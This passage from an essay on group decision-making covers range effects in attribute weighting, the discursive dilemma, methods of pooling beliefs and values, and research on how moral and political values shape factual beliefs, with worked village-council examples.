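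The overhead line costs the least and has the worst effect on farmland, so it scores 67 and the buried cable scores 33. The answers also imply that the officials value 45 hectares at £15 million, if every million matters equally to them.

Now suppose engineers can bury the cable for £13 million. The swing in cost falls to £3 million, a tenth of what it was, so it is worth 10 points instead of 100. The weights become 10/60 = 0.17 for cost and 50/60 = 0.83 for farmland, and the buried cable wins 83 to 17. If the officials had kept their old weights because cost was "still twice as important", the overhead line would have won 67 to 33. The village would have lost 45 hectares to save £3 million, though its officials valued the land at five times that.

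This limits how far a group can separate values from facts. Officials can say in advance that they care about money and farmland, and even how many pounds they would pay to save a hectare. But they can't give a meaningful weight to "cost" until they know roughly how much the options' costs differ.

### Whether people adjust their weights

People find it difficult to adjust their weights when the range of a consideration changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight six considerations for choosing a flat and six for siting a natural gas plant. They then changed the range of one consideration in each problem and asked for new weights. They told the students to take the ranges into account. Twenty students completed both problems, which gave 40 new weights, and only one was correct. Only 19 had moved in the right direction, about as many as expected from guessing.

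A student's new weights led to a different best option than the correct weights in only 3 of the 40 cases. But the correct weights had mostly changed only a little, so this doesn't show that people can safely ignore large changes of range.

A simpler experiment made the change in range more obvious. Students saw three cars that did 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon and also differed in weight. The experimenter considered mileage twice as important as weight. Then every car's mileage doubled, and 34 students had to say whether the two-to-one ratio should change. The ratio should have become four to one, because the range of mileage was now twice as wide. But 24 said no change was necessary, and only five gave exactly the right answer.

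The example is a little unfair to the students, because the experimenter's ratings treated every extra mile per gallon as equally valuable. Someone who cares about how much fuel she uses might disagree. Over 100 miles, a car that gets 30 miles per gallon uses 6.7 gallons less than one that gets 10, but a car that gets 60 uses only 3.3 gallons less than one that gets 20. For that person, the swing from 20 to 60 is half as valuable as the swing from 10 to 30, so she should *reduce* the weight on mileage.

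In most later experiments, people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found this with both of the methods they tested. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for their weights. When people rated how important each consideration was, the range did not affect their weights. When they compared swings or made trade-offs, it did, but less than the theory requires.

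Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index that is 0 if people don't adjust their weights and 1 if they adjust them fully. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62, and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. Swing weighting is therefore a big improvement on asking "how important is cost?", but people using it still don't adjust their weights fully.

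Monat illustrates the danger with a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car gets 10 points for price and the most expensive gets 0, the cheapest wins easily, although the most expensive is better in every other way and costs only $200 more. Fully adjusting the weights for the narrow price range reduces the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car wins. But if the buyer adjusts only as much as Fischer's participants did with swing weighting, the weight on price falls only to 0.51, and the cheapest car still wins on Monat's figures, by 5.07 to 4.94.

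Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale in advance at what the buyer considers very good and very bad, instead of using the best and worst options available. For a television, $4,000 might score 10 and $6,000 might score 0. A difference of $50 changes the score by only a quarter of a point, so it can't dominate the decision. Monat thinks ordinary importance weights are good enough with such scales because people are reluctant to change those weights anyway.

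Fixed scales prevent small differences from looking large, but the weights still depend on where the scales end. If the television scale ran from $3,000 to $7,000, the same $50 would be worth half as many points, and price would need a larger weight to compensate. The buyer should therefore say how much the step from $6,000 to $4,000 matters to her. For a public decision, fixed scales also let officials set their weights while the experts are still working, as long as somebody has a rough idea of the range. If the range turns out to be wrong, an analyst can recalculate the weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt mention a study of nuclear waste sites in which the people setting the weights had assumed much larger differences than the sites actually had, and the researchers corrected the weights by formula.

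Ranges also affect what people buy, even when nobody asks them for weights. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which price increases that widened the range of prices on offer led to *more* purchases, apparently because a given price difference seemed smaller beside a larger one. Someone who keeps the same weight on "cost" when the range of costs grows makes a similar mistake, because each pound then counts for less.

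An analyst can catch some of these errors by working out the concrete trade-offs that the weights imply. The officials in the village may never have noticed that their weights imply 45 hectares are worth £15 million, and they can correct the weights if that seems absurd.

Officials who see the facts before setting the weights could pick weights that favour the option they already want. But to set swing weights, they need only the best and worst figures for each consideration. In Denver, the experts could have told the policymakers how much the bullets differed in stopping effectiveness and injury without saying which bullet was which.

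## When a group votes on facts and values separately

The officials who set the weights for the village's power line agreed with one another. Suppose instead that a council of three must decide whether to bury the cable, and its members disagree about both the facts and the values. They agree only that the village should bury the cable if two premises hold. The factual premise is that burying it would keep the farms in business, and the value premise is that keeping them in business is worth an extra £30 million.

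| | Would it keep the farms in business? | Is that worth £30 million? | Bury the cable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David | Yes | No | No |
| Ewa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the council accepts each premise, but a majority rejects the policy that follows from them, even though each member's votes are consistent.

The council buries the cable if it votes on each premise and derives its decision from the results (a premise-based procedure), but runs it overhead if it votes only on the policy (a conclusion-based procedure). The separation rule doesn't determine which procedure to use. Members who vote on the policy may still have separated the facts from the values privately, and most citizens' assemblies end with a direct vote on recommendations, even after a long evidence phase.

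### Why the two procedures disagree

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, gave it a more general name because any group that bases its decisions on reasons can face it. In his example, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the protection would work. (Calling a danger serious means that it is above a tolerable level, so even that premise is a mixed claim.)

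Pettit calls it a dilemma because the council may act against premises it has accepted if it votes on the policy, but may do something most of its members oppose if it votes on the premises. He also allows a group that notices the conflict to revise one of its premises.

The obvious step for the village would be to go back to the factual premise. If a good study convinced everyone that burying the cable would save the farms, Clara and Ewa would both vote to bury it, and the two procedures would give the same result. They would also give the same result if the study convinced everyone that the farms would close anyway, because all three members would then vote against burying it. With one factual premise and one value premise, the dilemma arises only while the group disagrees about the facts.

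It is hard to say how often this happens. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List considers large groups whose members judge two premises independently. If each member has a 60% chance of accepting each premise, about 60% will vote for each but only about 36% will accept both, so the policy will almost certainly lose a direct vote. The two procedures will almost certainly give different results whenever that chance is between 50% and about 71%. If each member is more likely to reject one of the premises than to accept it, the results will almost always match. List also calculates that if every combination of votes is equally likely, the results differ about a quarter of the time in large groups. None of these figures comes from real votes. Real voters who accept one premise may be more likely to accept the other, which would make the dilemma rarer.

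Premise votes can also block a policy that everyone wants. In another of List's examples, three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Any one of these would be enough to justify protection, but if the legislators vote on the reasons separately, each one loses by two votes to one and the habitat goes unprotected.

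Other voting rules don't solve the problem completely. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can do all of the following for a set of connected premises and conclusions:

- accept any combination of consistent individual views;
- count every member equally;
- decide each claim in the same way, from members' views on that claim alone;
- reach a decision on every claim;
- never contradict itself.

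A group therefore has to give something up. The premise-based procedure decides the policy without counting members' views on it, and the conclusion-based procedure leaves the premises undecided. A group could also require a very large majority for every claim, but many claims would then stay undecided.

### Which procedure is right more often

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) prove in *Democratic answers to complex questions* that if the policy question has a correct answer, the premise-based procedure is always better than the direct vote at reaching it for the right reasons. If only the answer matters, the premise-based procedure is usually better, but the direct vote is more reliable in some cases. Their shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, gives the formulas.

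They assume that each member has the same probability p of being right about each premise. They also assume that a member's chance of being right about one premise doesn't depend on whether she is right about the other, or on whether anyone else is right. With three members, the probability that a majority is right about a given premise is

M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, M is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so the majority is more reliable than any one member. This is a small case of the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If p is above a half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

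Suppose both premises are true, so the council should adopt the policy. The premise-based procedure gets this right if both majorities are right, which has a probability of 0.784² = 0.61. In a direct vote, a member supports the policy only if she is right about both premises, which has a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. The probability that at least two of the three members support it is 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.49.

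If both premises are false, the premise-based procedure gives the wrong result only if both majorities are wrong, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.216² = 0.95. In a direct vote, a member wrongly supports the policy only if she is wrong about both premises, which has a probability of 0.09, so the direct vote is right with probability 0.91³ + 3 × 0.91² × 0.09 = 0.98.

| | Premise-based procedure is right | Direct vote is right |
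|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61% | 49% |
| One true, one false | 83% | 89% |
| Both premises false | 95% | 98% |
| Average, if each premise is as likely true as false | 81% | 81% |

For three members of this ability, the two procedures are about equally accurate overall. The direct vote makes fewer mistakes when the policy is bad and more when it is good. Some of the direct vote's success comes from luck. If only the factual premise is false, a member who wrongly accepts it and wrongly rejects the value premise still correctly votes against the policy. Under the premise-based procedure, the group gets both premises right 61% of the time. In a direct vote, a majority votes correctly for the right reasons only 49% of the time.

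The balance changes in larger groups. If 101 members are each right 70% of the time on each premise, the premise-based procedure almost never fails. But when both premises are true, a direct vote adopts the policy only about 42% of the time, because each member still has a 49% chance of supporting it. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the direct vote does best in small groups with less competent members, when good policies are rare.

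List adds that the choice should depend on which mistake is worse. A council more worried about wasting £30 million than about losing the farms has a reason to prefer the direct vote, which is harder to pass.

The assumptions are demanding, though. Council members who hear the same engineer may all make the same mistake, and adding members then helps much less. People may also be better at judging the conclusion than the premises. List imagines the board of a space agency whose members can usually tell when a shuttle is unsafe but disagree about which part is faulty. If they vote on each part separately, they may clear every part and launch an unsafe shuttle. Similarly, a vote on general principles would leave out the villager's firmer judgment that seizing her neighbour's farm is wrong.

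### If value premises have no true answers

The calculation assumed that each member has a 70% chance of being right about whether the farms are worth £30 million. That makes sense only if the value premise is true or false independently of what the council thinks. Bovens and Rabinowicz claim only that some collective decisions have a right answer. List notes that philosophers disagree about whether ethical claims can be true, and suggests that those who think they can be true may want groups to vote on more such claims.

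Without this assumption, a majority for the value premise shows what most members care about, but no theorem implies that majority support makes the premise more likely to be correct. The factual premise is still true or false, so one can compare procedures by how often they select the policy that follows from the majority's values and the actual facts.

In the village, Clara and Ewa think the farms are worth the money and David doesn't. Suppose that these values are fixed and that each member has a 70% chance of being right about whether burying the cable would save the farms. The premise-based procedure follows the majority on the facts, so it is right 78% of the time. In a direct vote, David always votes no, so the policy passes only if Clara and Ewa both think it would save the farms. If it would, they both recognize this 49% of the time, so the direct vote is right 49% of the time. If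 it would not, they both wrongly think it would 9% of the time, so the direct vote is right 91% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely, the direct vote is right 70% of the time overall.

The premise-based procedure does better on average because it uses David's opinion about the facts, even though he rejects the value premise. This is a good argument for voting on the facts separately, and it works even if there is no moral truth. But it requires accepting the majority's values as the standard, which David may not do.

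### An incentive to misreport the facts

David opposes burying the cable, but if he votes honestly that burying it would save the farms, the premise-based procedure will bury it. If he votes no on that factual premise, the premise fails by two votes to one and the line goes overhead. Ewa can get the same result by pretending to think the farms aren't worth the money.

List describes a proof, from his work with Franz Dietrich, that this kind of voting can remove the difference between the procedures. If members care only about the final decision and vote accordingly, the premise-based procedure always produces the same decision as an honest direct vote.

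This may be worse for the separation rule than having no vote on the facts. If David misreports his view, the council will announce that burying the cable would not save the farms, though two of its three members believe it would. If it voted directly, the council would at least make no false claim about the farms.

List suggests that discussion may discourage members from misreporting their views on the premises, since people who have to defend their claims in public risk being caught, and talking may make them more cooperative. He admits that nobody knows how reliable this effect is. Members who care more about getting the premises right than about the outcome have no reason to misreport their views.

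### Pooling beliefs and values separately

Yes-or-no votes discard how sure people are. A council that wanted to maximise expected utility could instead combine its members' probabilities into one set and their utilities into another, and then calculate which option is best. This looks like an ideal form of separation. But Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that it can't satisfy four conditions that each look reasonable, unless the group simply adopts one member's beliefs:

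1. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
2. The group's utilities depend only on the members' utilities.
3. If the members agree in their beliefs, the group shares those beliefs.
4. The group never chooses an option if every member prefers another.

A dictator over beliefs is someone whose probabilities become the group's, whatever the others think. A council that pooled its members' opinions about the farms without such a dictator would sometimes have to reject a choice that all of them favoured.

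Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the conflict with two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel to the death at dawn. Either can still back out. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel 0 and losing −5. If a man's probability of winning is p, his expected utility from fighting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

Fighting is worth more than zero to a man if p, the probability he gives to winning, is more than 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is 85% sure that he will win, so fighting is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 to him, and both prefer to fight.

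Now suppose someone pools the two men's beliefs and values separately. The first man gives himself an 85% chance of winning and the second gives him 15%, so the average is 50%. Whoever wins, the two utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4 if they fight, compared with 0 if they don't. Pooling therefore favors calling off a duel that both men want.

Letting one man set the group's beliefs wouldn't be enough to change this. If the group accepts the first man's estimate of 85%, fighting is worth 0.1 in his utilities and 0.85 × (−5) + 0.15 × 1 = −4.1 in the second man's. The group would prefer the duel only if it weighted the first man's utilities more than 41 times as heavily as the second man's.

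### Spurious unanimity

The two men agree about what to do only because they want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs about which outcome is likely. If they had similar beliefs, at least one would back out. Gilboa and colleagues call this spurious unanimity, a phrase that the obituary *Philippe Mongin* credits to Mongin, an economist and philosopher. The obituary's example is a war that both sides want because each is confident of winning.

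Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that the duel should be forbidden. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already noticed in 1968 that every expert on a panel might prefer one option while their averaged probabilities and averaged utilities together favoured another. He thought that the panel should follow the averages.

They therefore replace the fourth condition with a weaker one that applies only to options for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. If every member is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. The new condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will probably win.

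This weaker condition makes separate pooling possible again. In a standard model of expected utility, Gilboa and colleagues prove that a group satisfies it exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities determines how to pool disputed ones. The proof begins with an event that every member gives a probability of a half. Every member is therefore indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so its own probability for the event must also be a half. The rest of the proof extends this to all events by reasoning about how their probabilities combine.

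The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They could be zero or negative, and giving one person all the weight would still satisfy the condition, so a group needs further rules to guarantee that everyone counts. It also has to decide how one person's utilities compare with another's. That comparison doesn't affect the decision in the duel, because if each man has an even chance, any positive weights on their utilities favour calling it off.

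### New evidence and how to average

Averaging probabilities causes trouble when new evidence arrives. Dietrich (2021) shows this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* with another version of the duel. The second man can now win in two ways, by being stronger or by having a better weapon. He also doesn't mind dying, so he gives losing a utility of 0. The first man's utilities are unchanged.

| Probability that ... | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
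|---|---|---|---|
| According to the first man | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| According to the second man | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Ordinary average | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Geometric average | 50.4% | 12.2% | 37.4% |

On average, the men give the first man's victory a utility of 0.5 and the second man's −2. The ordinary average of their beliefs gives each man a 0.5 chance of winning, so the duel's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.75. The group therefore rejects the duel, though both men again want to fight.

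They then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. If the group updates its averaged probabilities, the first man's chance of winning rises to 50/60, or 83%, and the duel is worth about 0.08. But if each man updates his own probabilities first, the first man's estimate becomes 94% and the second man's 50%. These average to 72%, which makes the duel worth about −0.19. So with the same evidence, the group should fight if it averages before updating but not if it averages afterward.

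A panel could easily have this problem if it averages several experts' probabilities in the spring and a new study comes out in the autumn. Updating that average on the study may lead to a different decision than asking the experts again.

Geometric averaging avoids the problem. For two people, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the duel, the first man's chance becomes about 80% whether the group pools before or after it learns about the weapon. Dietrich proves that if there are at least three possibilities, this is the only kind of pooling that always handles shared evidence consistently, given two further conditions. The group's preferences must change smoothly as its members' preferences change, and if the members share all their beliefs and are indifferent between two options, the group must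 be indifferent too. Members may have different weights, and the group still adds their utilities.

Geometric averaging also has problems. If anyone with any weight gives a possibility a probability of zero, so does the group, however likely everyone else thinks it is. The result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If the two men counted the two ways the second man could win as one possibility, the first man's pooled chance would fall from 50.4% to 50%. An ordinary average would not change. Dietrich replies that in practice people often change their own probabilities when someone points out a new way for something to happen, so ordinary averages aren't stable either.

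### Agreement for opposite reasons

Pooling can conflict with unanimity even when people agree on values. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, imagines two partners who would share the profits of an investment equally. The investment returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and otherwise nothing, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives the reverse. Each multiplies the two figures and gets 9%, so both would refuse. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for both, which gives a 25% chance of success, so they should invest.

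Gilboa and colleagues' condition supports refusing, because the partners agree that the chance of success is 9%. Averaging their probabilities of success directly also gives 9%. Geometric averaging over all combinations of the two events gives 25%. Dietrich would call the partners' agreement indirectly spurious, because they agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. His own example is a group whose members agree that Brexit would harm the British economy. Some believe this because they think government advisers predicted it and were right, and the others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong.

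Whether 9% or 25% is the better figure depends on whether a partner who is right about one event is probably right about the other. If so, 9% is reasonable, because the chance is 9% whichever partner is right about both. But if being right about one event is no sign of being right about the other, 25% is reasonable. Each partner might then be right about only one event, which would make the chance either 81% or 1%, and the average of all four possibilities (9%, 9%, 81% and 1%) is 25%. For a question about geology and another about law, 25% seems safer.

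Majority votes on separate premises can also override a unanimous decision. In Nehring's court example, a defendant must pay damages if he had a duty to take care, he was negligent and his negligence caused the harm. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these premises. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, and the court awards damages that no judge thinks are due. This can't happen with only two premises and simple majorities, because at least one person must belong to both majorities. With three premises that must all hold, requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each would prevent it. But Nehring proves that for some decisions, such as approving a project if it meets at least two of four criteria, every rule that decides each premise separately will sometimes override a unanimous decision, unless one member decides everything.

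Such conflicts can arise even with two premises if experts decide one and citizens decide the other. Suppose the village lets engineers decide the factual premise and residents decide the value premise. The engineers think that burying the cable would save the farms, but that the farms aren't worth £30 million. The residents think that the farms are worth it, but that burying the cable wouldn't save them. Both premises are accepted, so the village buries the cable even though everyone is against it.

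### Whether the group should defer

A defender of the separation rule can accept this result. The engineers have no special authority about what the farms are worth, and the residents know less than the engineers about what would save them. Their opposition to the policy rests on the engineers' values and the residents' factual beliefs, which the procedure was designed to leave out. But before acting, the village should tell the residents what the engineers believe and ask them again. If the residents accept the engineers' view, they will want to bury the cable, and the conflict with unanimity will disappear. If they still don't believe it, they distrust the engineers, and the village should find out why before spending the money.

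Nehring thinks that deferring to a unanimous choice is right in some situations and wrong in others. If the two partners are investing their own money and both want to refuse, there is a strong case for letting them, even if their reasons conflict, because people normally have a right to make mistakes with their own property. But if they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences have no weight of their own. Their job is to use the information in their estimates as well as possible, and they may reasonably rely on the 25%. Nehring acknowledges the odd consequence that either trustee acting alone would be right to refuse, while the two acting together might be right to invest.

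The village council is more like the trustees, because it is spending other people's money on a line that other people will live beside. The duellists are risking their own lives, so one might let them fight out of respect for their freedom, which is different from concluding that the duel is a good idea because both want it.

The theorems therefore count mainly against automatic deference to unanimous choices. Dropping Hylland and Zeckhauser's first condition would let the group's beliefs depend on its members' values, so its estimate of who would win the duel might change if one man came to fear death less. It also wouldn't solve the problem. Dietrich reports that Mongin proved in 1995 that, except in dictatorial cases, a group that maximises expected utility can't respect every unanimous preference when its members' beliefs differ. Mongin's proof doesn't assume that the group pools its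 beliefs and values separately.

The results for yes-or-no votes count a little more against separation, because such votes hide how sure members are and encourage people like David to misreport the facts. A council can reduce both problems by asking members for probabilities instead of votes on the factual premise, and by having them give their reasons in public. It can also check the result by taking a direct vote on the policy. If that vote disagrees with the result from the premises, the council should re-examine the disputed facts before following either.

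## Whether people keep facts and values apart

On the village council, Ewa said she opposed burying the cable only because she thought it wouldn't save the farms. If a study finds that it would, she should change her vote. Expecting her to do so assumes that she will judge the study without letting her values decide whether she believes it, and that her opposition depends on the factual claim she cited. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly by questioning people one at a time.

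### Moral views that change factual beliefs

Liu and Ditto (2013) argue in *What Dilemma?* that people often avoid moral conflict by adjusting their beliefs about consequences. Someone who thinks an act is wrong in itself would find it uncomfortable to admit that the act does a lot of good, so she comes to believe that it doesn't.

*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes a survey of more than 1,500 people about the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. Participants rated how wrong each practice was regardless of its effects, for example whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime. They then judged its effects, such as how well the death penalty deters crime and how often courts convict innocent people. On all four issues, the more wrong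 people thought a practice was in itself, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected from it.

The pattern also appeared in an invented case in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. People who thought pushing him was wrong also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley and would suffer more pain.

These correlations could arise because factual beliefs shape moral views. For example, a person may oppose the death penalty because she thinks it doesn't deter anyone. Liu and Ditto therefore asked participants about the death penalty before and after they read an essay that called it either moral or immoral in itself. Neither essay mentioned deterrence or wrongful convictions. Participants who read the essay against the death penalty came to see the punishment as more immoral, less likely to prevent crime, and more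 likely to kill innocent people. The other essay had the opposite effects.

This is good evidence that a moral argument can change factual beliefs without supplying any facts. But the chapter reports only the direction of the changes, not their size. Participants also answered the same questions before and after reading a one-sided essay, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

Some people may not regard this way of forming beliefs as a mistake. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime. A facilitator who tells a group to look only at the evidence may therefore be asking some members to do something they think is wrong.

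### Cultural outlook and perceived risk

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues studied a broader influence. Kahan and Braman begin *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* by noting that people who think gun control doesn't reduce violence also tend to think that global warming is not a serious threat and that abortion endangers women's health, even though facts about guns have no bearing on the climate. If people disagreed about the effects of gun laws only because the evidence is hard to understand, their beliefs should be scattered at random or vary with education.

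Kahan and Braman think the connection is cultural outlook, which they describe along two dimensions, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Individualists tend to dismiss environmental risks because taking them seriously would justify restrictions on business, while egalitarians readily accept them because they already distrust business for creating inequality.

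They propose several ways in which outlook could influence belief. People find it comforting to think that what they admire is also harmless. Their emotions about an activity affect how dangerous it seems. Most importantly, hardly anyone can check the evidence personally, so people rely on those they trust, who usually share their values. Relying on them requires no dishonesty or wishful thinking. A villager who asks her most sensible friend whether power lines are dangerous is behaving reasonably, but her sensible friends may all have got their opinions from one another.

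In *More Statistics, Less Persuasion*, an early draft on gun control, Braman and Kahan reported that cultural outlook predicted people's positions in a survey better than sex, race, region or political ideology. But the survey can't show that outlook caused anyone's factual beliefs, because it measured support for gun control, which someone may oppose on principle while accepting every statistic.

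In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and three colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a table of invented results. For some, the table was about a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used it, 223 got better, as did 107 of the 128 who didn't. The cream seems to work if one compares 223 with 107, but only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime in different cities.

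When the table was about guns, people were more likely to get the right answer if that answer suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among people who were bad with numbers and 45 among people who were good with them. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people with more mathematical skill use it selectively, checking the table carefully only when the obvious answer is unwelcome. The link with mathematical skill may not be general, since Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans.

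### Starting from different beliefs

Many of these findings have a rival explanation. The psychologists Tappin, Pennycook and Rand pointed out in 2020 that information that conflicts with a person's politics usually also conflicts with what she already believes (discussed in Lilley and Wheaton 2024, *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*). It can be rational to distrust a surprising report.

An invented example shows how this works. Farid thinks there is a 90% chance that a gun ban would reduce crime, and Greta thinks there is a 10% chance. They read a report that says it would. Both think there is an even chance that the report's author is reliable. A reliable author is always right, and an unreliable one might as well have tossed a coin. The report would therefore reach this conclusion 75% of the time if the ban reduces crime and 25% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, which states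 how evidence should change a probability, the new figures are:

- Farid: (0.9 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 96%
- Greta: (0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 25%

Greta now puts the chance that the author is reliable at 17%, and Farid puts it at 64%. Neither has made a mistake, and they could reach these estimates without caring what the answer to the question is, though an observer might accuse both of trusting only reports they like.

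Farid and Greta should still move in the same direction, and three such reports by different authors would bring Greta to 75%. So a panel whose members differ only in their starting beliefs should keep hearing good evidence. More evidence may not help a panel whose members are protecting their values.

The gun table is open to this objection, because someone with a strong opinion about gun laws has good reason to double-check a surprising result. The essay experiment is less open to it. The essays contained no factual claims to distrust, so different starting beliefs can't easily explain why participants changed their minds about deterrence.

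### Asking about values first

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, avoided the objection by giving people no new information. In January 2020 they asked a representative sample of Americans how likely six factual claims were to be true, choosing claims on which there was no clear scientific consensus. One was that all countries benefit economically from the free movement of labour, and another was that animals feel less pain than humans. One group of 375 people answered only these questions. Another 385 first said how far they agreed with six related value statements, such as that people should be free to migrate between countries.

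The value questions had no clear effect on the whole sample because people on the left and right moved in opposite directions. The averages below come from the regression in the 2021 version of *Motivated political reasoning*. They are on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean more belief in claims that support left-wing positions.

| | People on the right | People on the left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
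| Factual questions only | 3.32 | 3.59 | 0.27 |
| Value questions first | 3.20 | 3.67 | 0.47 |

Thinking about values widened the gap by 0.20 points, or about three quarters of its original size, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.34. Even the wider gap is less than half a point on the scale. The shift had no substantial effect on how much people gave to related charities.

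The researchers randomly assigned people to the two conditions, so different starting beliefs can't explain the result. But they acknowledge that the questions may have reminded people of their party as much as their values. Participants also weren't paid for accuracy, so some may have used the factual questions to show which side they were on.

This result suggests that if a group discusses its values before it looks for facts, as Keeney and Perlaviciute recommend, its members may disagree more about those facts. One compromise is to ask members for private estimates of the disputed facts before they discuss their values, and to show them those estimates again when they hear the evidence. Putting the facts first would not remove the disagreement altogether, since left and right already differed when nobody had asked about values. Barron and colleagues tested individuals answering a questionnaire,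 and a group with members from both sides might widen the gap further or correct it.

### Corrections that left attitudes alone

Accepting a fact may not change what people want to do. Americans greatly overestimate the number of immigrants in their country. In one study that Good Authority describes, their average guess was 28% of the population, when the real figure was 12%. People who guess higher also tend to be more hostile to immigration, but learning the true figure may not soften their views.

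Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested this in four national surveys between 2006 and 2010, leaving out Hispanic respondents. Some people only guessed the number of immigrants. Others guessed and then received the correct figure, and others received it without guessing. Everyone then said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, from 1 (a lot more) to 5 (a lot fewer). The table compares people who received the figure with those who only guessed.

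| Survey | What people received | Change in support for fewer immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A correction after guessing | +0.24 |
| 2008 | The figure alone | −0.29 |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | The figure alone | +0.23 |
| 2010, YouGov | The figure alone | +0.04 |

The 2008 survey alone might have led the researchers to conclude that accurate information makes people friendlier to immigration, and the 2006 survey alone that corrections backfire. In the two 2010 surveys combined, the effect of the figure was +0.10, with a plausible range from about −0.04 to +0.24. For comparison, strong Democrats scored 0.58 lower than strong Republicans in one of those surveys. The figure therefore almost certainly didn't soften people's views much in 2010. Corrections had no larger effect on people whose guesses were furthest from the truth, and telling people the share of immigrants in their own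 postal area made no clear difference either.

The published paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), extended this to seven experiments over 11 years. Respondents took in the information to some extent, but their attitudes to immigration did not consistently change. In one experiment, according to Sides's summary in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018), estimates fell by 6 percentage points among people who saw the correct figure and 11 points among those whose own guess was explicitly corrected.

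In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019) found something similar for politicians. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed people journalists' corrections of misleading claims by Donald Trump. The corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but had no measurable effect on how much they liked him. This is less surprising than the immigration result, because a voter can believe that Trump got the crime figures wrong and still prefer his policies, or think that his opponent is no more honest.

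### What a null result means

A correction can change a belief but not the attitude that seemed to depend on it. This can happen for several reasons, some of which are much bigger problems for the separation rule than others.

The attitude may never have depended on the fact that the researchers corrected. For example, a man who opposes immigration because he thinks it lowers wages in his trade has no particular reason to care whether immigrants are 12% or 28% of the population.

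The value premise may also be so strong that no realistic number would matter. Someone who thinks a country should preserve its traditional culture at almost any cost may find 12% far too many. Similarly, no result of the study on the nuclear plant would have changed Anna's decision. Her reasoning was sound, and so is this person's, given what he values. The correction still helps a little, because his opponents now know they have to argue about culture.

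The more troubling possibility is that people form the attitude first and look for a factual reason afterwards. Hopkins and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that people who dislike immigration may guess high because a high number fits how they feel. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call the general process of constructing factual-seeming justifications for moral evaluations "factualization". If someone's reasons came after the attitude, a group can refute them one at a time without getting any closer to agreement.

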